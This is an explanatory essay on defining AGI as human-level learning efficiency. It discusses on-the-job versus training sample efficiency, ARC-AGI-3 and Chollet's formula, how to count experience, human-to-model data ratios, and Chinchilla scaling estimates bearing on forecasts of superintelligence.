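# Human-level learning efficiency as a definition of AGI, and what it implies for forecasts of superintelligence

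## What learning efficiency is and why some people define AGI by it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's, but researchers have never agreed on what would count as one. Most proposed definitions require the system to do certain work, or pass certain tests, about as well as people do. Some researchers instead define AGI as a system that can learn new skills and jobs from as little experience as a person needs, even if it knows rather little at first.

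The learning definition of AGI is based on sample efficiency, which is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A person who needs ten examples is a more efficient learner than a computer that needs ten thousand, even if the computer processes them all in a minute.

Suppose a firm hires an accountant who can already read a balance sheet and knows the tax rules. She does not know which clients send their receipts late, how her manager wants a memo laid out, or which of two nearly identical spreadsheets the firm uses, and hardly any of this is written down. She makes mistakes in the first week, colleagues correct her once or twice, and by the fourth week she has mostly stopped making them. An exam on her first morning, on which good tax software might outscore her, would measure the skills she brought with her but not how few corrections she would need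 to learn the rest.

### How a language model learns, and why it usually stops

Most of the AI systems discussed here are built around a large language model, which is a type of neural network. A neural network passes data, in the form of numbers, through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. The weights store what the model has learned, and training adjusts them.

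The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, describes the usual stages of training. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model, many of them text from the internet. The model predicts the next word, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the weights to make that word slightly more likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers prepare the model for use by training it further on chosen examples, such as a large set of radiological images. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens the behaviour that led to good scores.

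After that, the developer releases the model, and in most products the weights don't change until the next update. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights, as the AI publication Transformer points out in *Teaching AI to learn*. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the example of a coding assistant that makes the same mistake on a customer's code after a hundred corrections.

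Developers have reasons to keep a model's weights fixed. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists the cost of training equipment, the evaluation and safety checks that every update would require, and catastrophic forgetting. Forgetting is the technical obstacle, because new training changes the same weights that hold the old skills and can overwrite earlier behaviour. The more an update changes the model, the greater the damage. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a small test in which researchers trained Qwen3 models on twenty facts, one after another, and checked whether each model could still use the earlier ones. When a model stopped using a fact, it sometimes still assigned that fact a raised probability, so the fact was not always completely lost.

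Transformer notes that bad actors could easily turn a model racist if every user's feedback changed its weights. An operator can delete a harmful document from a database that a model consults, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

A model with fixed weights can still adapt to what is in its current input, which researchers call in-context learning. Dwarkesh Patel gives an example in a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he interviews AI researchers. When he writes an essay with a language model, its early suggestions are bad. About four paragraphs in, he rewrites a paragraph and shows it to the model, and the next suggestions can be good. The model loses what it learned when the session ends.

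The harness, the software that feeds a model input, carries out its actions and manages its memory, can save written notes for later use. Tablan and colleagues tested this with simulated bank customers, using a note-keeping system made by the company they work for. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded about 25% of the time when it could search the bank's policy documents but had no notes. It succeeded about 40% of the time when it could also write itself lessons from the correct handling of cases it had failed. The agent saw each case four times, so some of the gain comes from retrying cases after receiving the answer. Patel doubts that notes can carry much skill. He compares the method to a saxophone teacher who lets a pupil make one attempt, sends her away at the first mistake, and writes instructions from which the next pupil has to play Charlie Parker.

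### Training efficiency and on-the-job efficiency

A model therefore learns in two periods, before release and after it, and its sample efficiency can differ greatly between them. Training efficiency is its sample efficiency before release, counted over all its training data. On-the-job efficiency is its sample efficiency after release, counted over the experience it needs to master a new task. For the accountant, training corresponds to her whole life before her first morning at work, including childhood and school, and on-the-job learning corresponds to the month that follows.

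Present systems have poor training efficiency. Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026) that it is unclear whether this efficiency has improved much in recent years, and that models have got better mainly because developers gave them more and better data. For each skill, hundreds of human experts write worked examples and marking schemes. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning generates hundreds or thousands of attempts at it.

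Patel also explains that companies can tolerate this inefficiency because they pay for the training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. This makes it affordable to train a model on all the public code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. A person who had to read that much code before becoming a competent programmer would reach retirement age with most of it unread.

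A system whose training was enormously wasteful could still master a new job from a handful of corrections. It is also possible to overestimate how fast a system learns, because it may seem to learn a task in minutes when it is mostly recalling something very similar from its training data. The claim that AI "learns less efficiently than people" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether it refers to training or to what the finished system learns at work.

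### Who defines AGI by learning

The best-known definition based on learning comes from AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet argued that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, and his formula for it accounts for the system's prior knowledge and amount of experience. His reason is that skill alone can mislead. As ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains, developers with unlimited data or unlimited built-in knowledge can give a system any level of skill they like, which hides how well it would cope with something new. Programs that play the board game Go better than any person are a standard example of such skill.

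Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes puzzle tests based on this idea. On its website, the foundation defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper introducing one of those tests, defines it more fully as the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The fuller definition is better for forecasting because it covers the range of skills a system can learn. Read literally, the shorter one would include a system that could learn only board games, as long as it learned them as efficiently as humans do.

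The test in that paper consists of small video games without instructions. The foundation counts the moves a player needs when first playing each game, but not the data used to train an AI player. The test therefore measures on-the-job efficiency, and a system could match people on it even if it was trained on more material than anyone could read in a lifetime.

Patel spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to do simple jobs for his podcast, such as tidying transcripts and picking out clips. He rated the results five out of ten and still hires people for this work. He argues that people are useful less for their raw intelligence than because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice. His editors became very good by noticing small things about what the audience liked. His milestone is therefore an AI that learns any white-collar job "as easily,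 organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human". After six months, for instance, an AI video editor would understand his preferences and his channel as well as a human editor does. Patel uses this milestone for forecasting and does not claim that it defines AGI.

In a reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees that learning on the job is very useful but thinks AIs differ from people in this ability only by degree. Greenblatt thinks people mostly learn by noticing that something went well or badly and learning a lot from that one instance, while AIs are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each instance but are improving at both.

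Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, reaches a similar view by criticizing the term AGI. In a late 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that "a human being is not an AGI". Any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning, which is learning that continues during use and lasts without displacing earlier skills. Sutskever envisions "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", a great student who knows very little but could be sent off to become a programmer or a doctor. Patel asked whether he meant a mind that can learn every job, as opposed to one that already knows how to do them all, and Sutskever said yes.

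Chollet, Patel and Sutskever share a criterion but attach it to different terms. Chollet uses it to define AGI, Patel to mark a point on the way to very powerful AI, and Sutskever to describe superintelligence. A forecaster who quotes one of them in support of another can go wrong just by overlooking this difference. A neutral name for the shared criterion is the "learning-efficiency milestone", meaning the point at which an AI system learns new skills from no more experience than a person needs.

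In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, propose dropping the term AGI and aiming for systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important. They object even to Chollet's wording because they think human abilities are too specialised to be called "general". But they also offer a practical argument for definitions based on learning, which is that speed of adaptation to a new task is one thing to measure, whereas a performance definition needs an ever-longer list of tests. This slightly overstates the advantage, because someone still has to choose which new tasks to time.

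### Rival definitions

The main alternatives define AGI by what a system can already do. OpenAI's charter uses economic output, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues use breadth, requiring the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult across the main mental abilities. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades systems by how well they perform compared with people, up to expert level and beyond, and over how wide a range of tasks. ARC Prize accepts the economic definition as a useful goal but rejects it as a measure of intelligence, for the reason Chollet gave about buying skill.

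The same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definition. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based solely on task performance. It failed under the breadth and learning definitions, and couldn't be judged under the economic one without figures on how much human labour AI had replaced. Aguilera Briones was the only scorer, and AI has improved a great deal since, so the individual verdicts are of little use now. The disagreement among them is harder to dismiss, because the definitions measure different things.

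### Superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Superintelligence, in the usual sense, is AI that far exceeds the best people, or large groups of them, at nearly all cognitive work. Sutskever's 15-year-old would not be superintelligent at first. One proposed route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. In the interview with Sutskever, Patel describes how an efficient learner might start this process by becoming as good as Sutskever at machine-learning research, or perhaps better, so that the learning algorithm itself keeps improving. Patel also describes a route that needs no such research, in which many copies of one learner take different jobs and combine what they learn. Both routes require more than the definition supplies, which is only that a system learns as efficiently as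 a person.

A forecast of superintelligence that starts from the learning-efficiency milestone therefore depends on whether the milestone is enough for AGI, or whether a system could reach it and still lack something that human work requires. It also depends on what happens after a system reaches the milestone, and how quickly. The definition of AGI also affects the date. In 2025 Patel put even odds on AI handling a small business's taxes by 2028, and on AI learning any white-collar job the way a person does by 2032. Two forecasters who agreed with both estimates could still give dates for AGI four years apart if one used the term for the first event and the other for the second.

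## How to state the definition so that it can be tested

Testing whether a system "learns as efficiently as a human" requires specifying what counts as experience, which tasks to use and which humans to compare it with. Forecasters have already had trouble with such details. In 2016 a survey asked AI researchers when a program could beat professional game testers at every Atari video game using no knowledge specific to the games. Google DeepMind later announced that its program Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games in the usual set. Katja Grace examined whether this met the survey's milestone in *Atari early*, an article for AI Impacts. The testers behind the baseline had practised for only two hours, and Grace found higher scores online for some of the games. It was also debatable what "no game specific knowledge" ruled out.

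Such choices are easier to make before anyone has a result to defend.

### The unit of experience

Developers already count training data in tokens, each usually a word or part of one. This makes tokens a convenient unit for training efficiency, but they are a poor measure of the data people receive, much of which isn't text. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, guesses on the forum LessWrong that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, though he notes that people disagree about how to calculate this.

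Employers count hours, but a machine can work faster than a person, and many copies can work at once. A test therefore has to count hours at the task's normal speed and add them up over all copies. Atari 100k, a common test for game-playing programs, works this way. It stops a program after 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play at normal speed, however long the computer takes.

A third option is to count actions, as *ARC-AGI-3* does with moves in its video games, ignoring any reasoning between moves. This penalises a program that blindly tries everything. The winner of ARC Prize's 2025 preview competition completed 18 levels, more than any rival, but took 255,964 actions, according to *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). ARC Prize's charts of human play stop at 600 actions a game, although some people needed more. However, counting actions leaves out whatever a learner picks up by reading or watching,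 such as what a trainee learns from studying the manual for a week before touching the ledger.

Real-world trials are complete attempts at the actual task, with a result the learner can see. They are the best unit when a faster computer can't produce more of them, as with a firm that closes its books once a year. Because trials differ enormously in size, the count only makes sense when the person and the machine attempt the same task. For office work, hours and real-world trials together cover most of what an employer has to supply.

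### What the learner may bring with it

The LessWrong essay that Byrnes was answering argues that sample efficiency is poorly defined until someone specifies the learner's priors, meaning what it already knows or assumes. Some of the essay's best evidence comes from a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who disguised the objects in a simple platform game so that players could no longer tell a ladder from a wall or a monster from a block. With the main visual cues all masked, players took over twenty minutes to finish instead of under two, so much of what had looked like fast learning was prior knowledge.

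In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel disagrees with people who would also count evolution as training. He argues that the human genome has no room for a trained brain, because it holds about three gigabytes while a leading model takes up terabytes. He thinks evolution found good settings and goals for learning, and that the learning itself happens within a lifetime. It also makes practical sense to leave evolution out, because nobody knows how to express it in hours or trials.

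Childhood and pre-training are harder to set aside. It makes sense to count them when comparing learning algorithms, but an employer, who pays for neither, can reasonably ignore them. Byrnes describes a comparison between these two, which leaves out both learners' general preparation but counts their preparation for the particular task. He agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with all the data of the driverless-car company Waymo. But he says no existing general learning algorithm would drive as well as a person if it spent the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then had 30 hours at the wheel.

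It is difficult to decide where general preparation ends. Patel pointed out in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies train models in advance to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, whereas people do not rehearse every program they might need. A school-leaver who took one spreadsheet class is still a beginner at bookkeeping, but a model that has practised on a hundred thousand accounting spreadsheets probably isn't. It would be hard to say how many spreadsheets a model could practise on and still count as a beginner.

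### Which tasks and which people

No test can cover "any skill a human can acquire", so a test has to use a sample of skills. The simplest sample is a single task. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), a question on a forecasting website, concerns one Atari game and a limit of 30 minutes. The question is precise, but success at the game would be little evidence that the program could learn bookkeeping.

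A longer published list of tasks covers more but encourages developers to train for it. A secret list helps only if its tasks are unlike the public ones. The foundation saw a sign of this problem when it tested Google's Gemini 3 on one of its older puzzle sets. In its reasoning, the model matched numbers to the correct colours, although the prompt had not mentioned this code, which suggests that similar puzzles were well represented in its training. *ARC-AGI-3* therefore uses secret games that are deliberately different from the public ones.

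Because the definition covers any skill, the share of tasks a system passes is a better measure than its average score. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program, averaged 2.43 on Atari 100k, where the human baseline is 1, but it still did badly on some games that need long exploration before any reward appears.

"Human level" can mean different things within one paper. *VISTA* (2026), which tests a harness on games and visual puzzles, takes its human scores from three groups: 486 members of the public, 106 people recruited online, and 16 adults who all had at least a bachelor's degree. Newcomers fit the definition better than experts, who have already done most of their learning. The newcomers' median score is also less affected by a few brilliant or bored participants than their best or average score.

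Even the median depends on whether people who never finish are counted. ARC Prize sets the human baseline for each level of its games at the median among players who completed that level. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten participants solved one game, but only six of twelve solved another. On the last level of the second game, the median finisher ranks about fourth among the twelve who started, so an AI that matched the baseline would have beaten most of them.

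### How good the learner must become, and for how long

A low performance standard favours a learner that starts quickly and then stalls, while a high one may make the test last years. A prediction-market question about AI game-playing in 2028, mirrored on Mantic, sets both a skill level and a learning speed. According to a comment there, the AI must reach the level of a human amateur and improve at a rate within a factor of ten of a person's. This is a generous allowance, since a machine could take 400 hours to learn a job that a person learned in 40.

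For a job, a natural bar is that a supervisor accepts the system's work about as often as work from established staff. An employer needs the skill to still be there next month and after the employee has learned something else, so a demonstration on the final day isn't enough. People forget too, so it is fair to require that the system forget no more than they do over the same break.

Retention also depends on what counts as part of the system. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol improved when the software let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the later GPT-6 Astra scored at best 62.7% on the same test with only the notes it selected, and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features. Those features are general, so it is reasonable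 to count them as part of the learner.

A fair test would allow any harness that the developer finished before seeing the tasks. A harness built for particular tasks can raise a model's score through the engineers' work. In an experiment described in *ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game by itself and 97.1% with a specially engineered harness. Much of that difference came from the engineers, and on another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

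### Computing cost and machine-made practice

It is better to publish a system's cost beside its result than to combine the two, because the price of computing can fall without any change in how the system learns. Cost still matters to anyone who wants to run many copies. ARC Prize estimates that a participant's brain used less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game, and it paid each participant about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. In a similar run, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so it was more efficient than people in actions but far less efficient in money.

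Some programs practise on experience they generate themselves. Dreamer 4 learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It built a model of how the game behaves and practised inside that model. It never played the real game during training, so its number of live trials was zero.

Byrnes objects to leaving such practice out when comparing machines with people. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, trained on 40 million games against itself. Byrnes says he would still care about the 40 million even if AlphaZero had needed only 100 of them to learn the rules. He also argues that a person who replays a chess game in his head is mostly not taking in anything else, so mental rehearsal replaces other experience instead of adding to it.

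His argument is convincing if the aim is to compare learning algorithms. But a forecaster who wants to know how soon AI could master jobs where real trials are scarce has good reason to leave out the imagined games, since a computer can generate them without more real trials. Only practice that the system creates for itself should be exempt. A simulator that engineers build for the task contains their knowledge of it, so it should count as task-specific preparation.

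### Chollet's formula

The most careful attempt to put these choices into one expression is in Chollet's 2019 paper. In simplified form, it is:

$$\text{intelligence} = \underset{\text{tasks in scope}}{\text{average}}\left[\text{value} \times \text{skill} \times \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right]$$

The scope is the set of tasks on which the evaluator judges the system, and value is the weight the evaluator gives each task. Skill is the level of performance the system must reach. Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good test solution that the best solution to the training examples does not supply. It is zero if the training solution also solves the test, and close to one if that solution is almost useless there. Priors are the share of the test solution already present in the system when learning starts. Experience is the new, relevant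 information about that solution that the system receives while learning. The full version also averages over the sets of training material that could bring a system to the required skill.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.8, and each takes in 0.3 of experience. The first starts with priors of 0.1, so its fraction is 0.8 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3), or 2. The second starts with priors of 0.5, so its fraction is 0.8 ÷ (0.5 + 0.3), or 1. The second system's fraction is half as large because it started with more knowledge.

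The formula measures experience by how much new, task-relevant information it gives the learner, rather than by the quantity of data. A thousand copies of one invoice add almost nothing after the learner has absorbed the first. Pre-training lowers a model's score only to the extent that it bears on the task, so reading trillions of words of fiction before learning bookkeeping would lower the score only slightly. The formula therefore penalizes language models less than a plain count of tokens would.

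Evaluators can choose the scope and the values and measure skill, but they cannot compute the other three terms for a real system. Chollet defines all three through algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can find that length. Data compression gives a rough upper limit on the length for simple cases, but nobody has written a complete program for competent bookkeeping.

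Practical tests replace the missing terms with design rules. ARC Prize tries to make priors equal by using only core knowledge, which people have from birth or pick up very early, such as the idea that objects persist. It uses the number of examples or moves as a proxy for experience. For generalisation difficulty it relies on novelty, which *ARC-AGI-3* checks with a crude variant of Chollet's measure. Two games count as too similar if one program could solve both and be at most half the combined length of two separate programs.

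These substitutes work for abstract puzzles, but a test of jobs can't equalise priors in the same way, because almost any job involves language, customs and software that a person or a model may already know. The formula may also be incomplete. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), which is written partly as a dialogue, accepts that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. Forecasters don't need to settle this, because the milestone concerns only how fast a system learns.

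### One bookkeeping job, counted three ways

In an example with made-up numbers, a person and an AI system each learn to keep a small firm's books in 40 hours and end up equally good. The person spends all 40 hours on the firm's real accounts and enters 400 transactions, with a supervisor correcting the mistakes. The AI spends 10 hours on 100 real transactions and the other 30 practising on 50,000 transactions it invents. For earlier experience, the table uses figures from Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, which are about 200 million tokens of language for a person by adulthood and at least 10 trillion for a leading model.

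| What counts as experience | Person | AI system | Verdict on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 hours only | 40 hours | 40 hours | As efficient as the person |
| All prior experience too | About 200 million tokens | At least 10 trillion tokens | At least 50,000 times less efficient |
| Real trials, not simulated ones | 400 transactions | 100 transactions | Four times more efficient |

Both learners are the same in every row. In the second row, the 40 hours of bookkeeping hardly matter. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, they would add about 80,000 words, less than a thousandth of what the person had already heard and read. The result in the third row depends on leaving out the invented transactions. If they counted, the AI would have needed 50,100 trials, about 125 times the person's 400. The same rule must apply to people. Bookkeeping courses are full of invented firms, so a person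 who had learned partly from a textbook would also have some simulated practice to leave out.

The first count is the most useful to the firm's owner, who has to provide 40 hours of work and supervision for either learner. The second is relevant to whether AI companies could do the same in a field with little training data. The third matters most where trials are slow, expensive or dangerous.

### A draft milestone

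Patel's forecast of an AI that learns any white-collar job the way a person does can serve as the basis for a question with a definite answer:

> By 31 December 2032, will one AI system learn at least 18 of 20 newly drawn desk jobs from no more experience than the median human newcomer needs?

The question would need terms like these:

- After the developer has fixed the system's weights and harness, an independent panel draws 20 jobs at random from a national list of occupations that people do mainly at a computer. It places each job in a real organisation that has never published its files or procedures.
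- If the system already meets the required standard on its first day in a job, the panel draws a replacement.
- At least 30 paid adults, with the usual entry qualifications but no experience of the job, learn each one for comparison. The median includes everyone who starts, and people who give up rank last.
- A learner reaches the standard when supervisors, without knowing who did the work, accept it as often as they accept work from staff with a year in the post.
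- The panel counts hours in the job's own time and real pieces of work, added up over all copies of the system. The system must need no more of either than the median newcomer.
- General training before the draw does not count. After the draw the system may update its own weights and notes and invent its own practice, but the developer may not add data, tools or instructions.
- Thirty days after learning the last job, the system must still do all the jobs it has passed, losing no more skill than people lose over an equal break.
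- The panel publishes the computing cost and the amount of self-made practice, with no limit on either.

The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and a stricter panel might insist on all 20 jobs.

Because the list of occupations is public, a developer could prepare practice material for every entry. The first-day test removes jobs that the system can already do, but not a job of which it knows nine-tenths and learns the rest in an afternoon. The panel could invent new occupations, much as ARC Prize invents games, but the results would then be weaker evidence about real work. The first-day test could also make the question resolve "no" while a system was doing most office work, because if the system could already do nearly every desk job, the panel might never find 20 that it still had to learn.

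The test would also leave out jobs with long apprenticeships, such as actuarial work, because the panel can't wait years for newcomers to become competent. In practice, the panel would choose jobs that people learn in weeks or months. A system could also pass even if its training was hugely wasteful or it failed at all physical work. It could pass even if it cost a million dollars per job, in which case nobody would run many copies.

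Someone also has to organise and pay for the test, and a developer might prefer not to enter. The 2016 survey avoided these problems by asking when the Atari result would be "feasible", which *Atari early* explains as meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it within a year if it chose to. No demonstration is needed under that wording, but the answer depends on someone's opinion of what a lab could do.

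## How to compare the data that people and AI systems need

The figure of 50,000 in the bookkeeping example is the ratio of the text used to train a leading model to the language a person takes in while growing up. This ratio can change by a factor of thousands depending on what counts as data.

The figure of 200 million tokens for a person assumes 2,000 words an hour, the rate in Patel's June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. At 16 waking hours a day, that makes 210 million words in 18 years. Tokens are often shorter than words, so the token count would be somewhat higher, but not by enough to matter here. Patel puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore uses 50,000 times as many as a person, and one trained on 200 trillion uses a million times as many. Companies seldom publish the figure for their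 best models. For models that anyone can download, Meta reported about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3. Those are 75,000 and 180,000 times Patel's figure for a person.

Children also learn from what they see and touch. Patel estimates that all the senses together would supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which lowers the ratio a great deal:

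| What counts as the person's experience | Ratio for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens | Ratio for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Language only (200 million tokens) | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| All senses, at 10 billion tokens | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| All senses, at 100 billion tokens | 100 | 1,000 |

Counting bits instead of tokens can reverse the result. A human retina sends the brain roughly 10 million bits a second, according to an estimate scaled up from measurements on guinea pigs. The LessWrong essay that Byrnes was answering calculates from this that a child's eyes deliver about 2.4 quadrillion bits by the age of 12, after allowing for the overlap between the two eyes. At four bits a token, 40 trillion tokens of text contain about 160 trillion bits, so by this count the child has received about 15 times as much data as the model.

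### Whether the senses explain the gap

Raw bits are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, points out that most sensory input is redundant. For example, someone sitting at a screen sees nearly the same picture from one second to the next. It also says that training models on images as well as text has not greatly changed how quickly they improve with more data.

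People who lack a sense provide a more direct test. Patel and Byrnes both note that people born blind are about as intelligent as everyone else, apart from tasks that depend on sight, and Byrnes says the same of deafblind people. If Byrnes is right that vision supplies more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, a blind person would take in less than 1 billion of the 100 billion tokens that a sighted person does. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would then have used more than 10,000 times as much data as a blind person, compared with 100 times as much as a sighted person.

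This is good evidence that people do not need most of the visual data they receive. It doesn't show that language alone would be enough, because a blind child still hears, handles objects and learns what happens when she drops them. Patel also argues that deaf people who sign and read take in far less than 200 million tokens of language. This argument is less convincing, because signing is also language and a deaf child in a signing household may see a great deal of it.

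### Evolution and earlier knowledge

Some people count evolution as a kind of pre-training. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained brain, and if anything he understates the point. The genome has about three billion letters, at two bits each, so it would fit in less than one gigabyte. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, so the genome holds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per synapse.

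The genome therefore can't list the strengths of the connections. It could still greatly reduce the data people need, because a short instruction can replace many examples. For example, a programmer can write a few lines of code that make a network treat a cat the same way wherever it appears in a picture, so the network doesn't have to learn about cats separately in each part of the picture.

Patel has another reply that does not depend on the size of the genome. If pre-training only made up for evolution, a pre-trained model should learn its next skill from as little data as an educated adult needs. He says an adult can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, while a model needs the equivalent of all hundred. This fairly describes how companies train models, but a finished model can also pick up an unfamiliar programming tool from its manual, so his point depends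 partly on tests of how efficiently models learn on the job.

A related objection is that people start with useful knowledge. In the disguised platform game of Dubey and colleagues, players without their usual visual cues explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising the route. Most of the disguises hardly affected a reinforcement-learning program that played a smaller version, because it had never used those cues. It did slow down when objects with the same function no longer looked alike.

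The experiment is a strong argument against comparing a person's first few minutes at a game with the training of a program that starts from nothing. It is a much weaker argument against Patel's ratio, which already counts everything a person has heard since birth and, in the lower rows of the table, everything they have seen. That count covers the years when people learned most of what they know about ladders and monsters, and leaves out only inborn knowledge.

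### A model with a person's share of text

Patel's ratio does not account for the level of skill each learner reaches. A leading model is trained on enough law, chemistry and Portuguese to answer a wider range of questions than any single person could. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict the next word better than people can. Nobody knows how many tokens a leading model would have needed to learn only what an average adult knows.

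An easier approach is to train a model on about as much text as a person encounters and test what it learns. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, using 100 million tokens, about as much language as a child encounters by the age of 12 or 13. Their largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. After careful tuning, it answered 38% of a set of easier school science questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions about a short passage, it scored 45%, which is worse than guessing, and an extra training technique raised this to 55%.

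Most 12-year-olds would do far better. The model had never seen or touched anything, so the result doesn't settle the argument about the senses, but it shows that the breadth of leading models' knowledge cannot be the whole reason they need so much text. The result is also hard to reconcile with the claim in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that networks learn from small amounts of data about as well as people in like-for-like tests. The essay compares, for example, the games AlphaZero played with all the games human professionals have ever played, but no single professional learned from all those games.

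### Whether a larger model would close the gap

Larger models learn more from each token. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, perhaps models need more data than people just because they are smaller than the brain.

A formula from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, makes it possible to estimate how much size could help. It is often called the Chinchilla law, after a model they trained:

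$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not completely predictable. The middle term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the last is the loss from having too little data. A, B, a and b are constants fitted to the results of many training runs.

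The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. A model is compute-optimal if no other split between size and data would give a lower loss for the same computing. This happens when

$$a\,\frac{A}{N^{a}} = b\,\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

The size term is then b/a times the data term, and together they make (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. Now suppose the model could have unlimited parameters, so that the size term disappears. The same loss would need only a smaller amount of data, D′, where

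$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,b}} = \left(1+\frac{b}{a}\right)\frac{B}{D^{b}} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

The answer doesn't depend on A, B, E or the model's original size. With the published values, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, it is about 8.5. Patel gives it as roughly 10.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues checked the original fit using 240 data points reconstructed from DeepMind's results. Their estimates of E and b differed significantly from the published ones. Epoch AI, the research group that released the work, adds that the published constants were inconsistent with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind had used for Chinchilla. The corrected values, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, lower the answer to about 7.1. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis fitted the same law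 to different text and got constants that bring the answer back to 8.5. Combining the ends of their 95% intervals gives a range of about 6 to 13.

So size alone would reduce a ratio of 50,000 to about 6,000, and the lowest ratio in the table, 100, to about 12. With the corrected constants, a model 20 times larger, about the size of a brain by Patel's figures, would need about a quarter of the data and five times as much computing. To need a sixth of the data, a model would have to be about 450 times larger and use 75 times as much computing.

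These numbers apply only to models that start out compute-optimal. Kim, Kotha and colleagues note in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* that developers now often train small models on around 2,000 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. Under the corrected law, a model of unlimited size could match an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens while using about 170 times less data. Much of the apparent inefficiency of small commercial models therefore results from their developers' deliberate choice to keep them small.

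We also have good reasons to distrust the formula this far from the evidence. Because it adds separate terms for model size and data, it predicts that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a huge one. Xu and colleagues found that a shortage of text hurt larger models more, and proposed a law in which size and data interact. Repeating the derivation with their law and constants gives a saving of only about 2.5 times. However, they fitted the law to models that read the same text many times, for which the computing used is not simply N × D, and they used at most 400 million different tokens.

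*Skaling* (2026) tested another law of this type. Its error was about a sixth of the Chinchilla law's when both were fitted to one limited set of training runs and used to predict results far beyond the range of that set. The two laws were almost equally accurate when fitted to the full set of runs.

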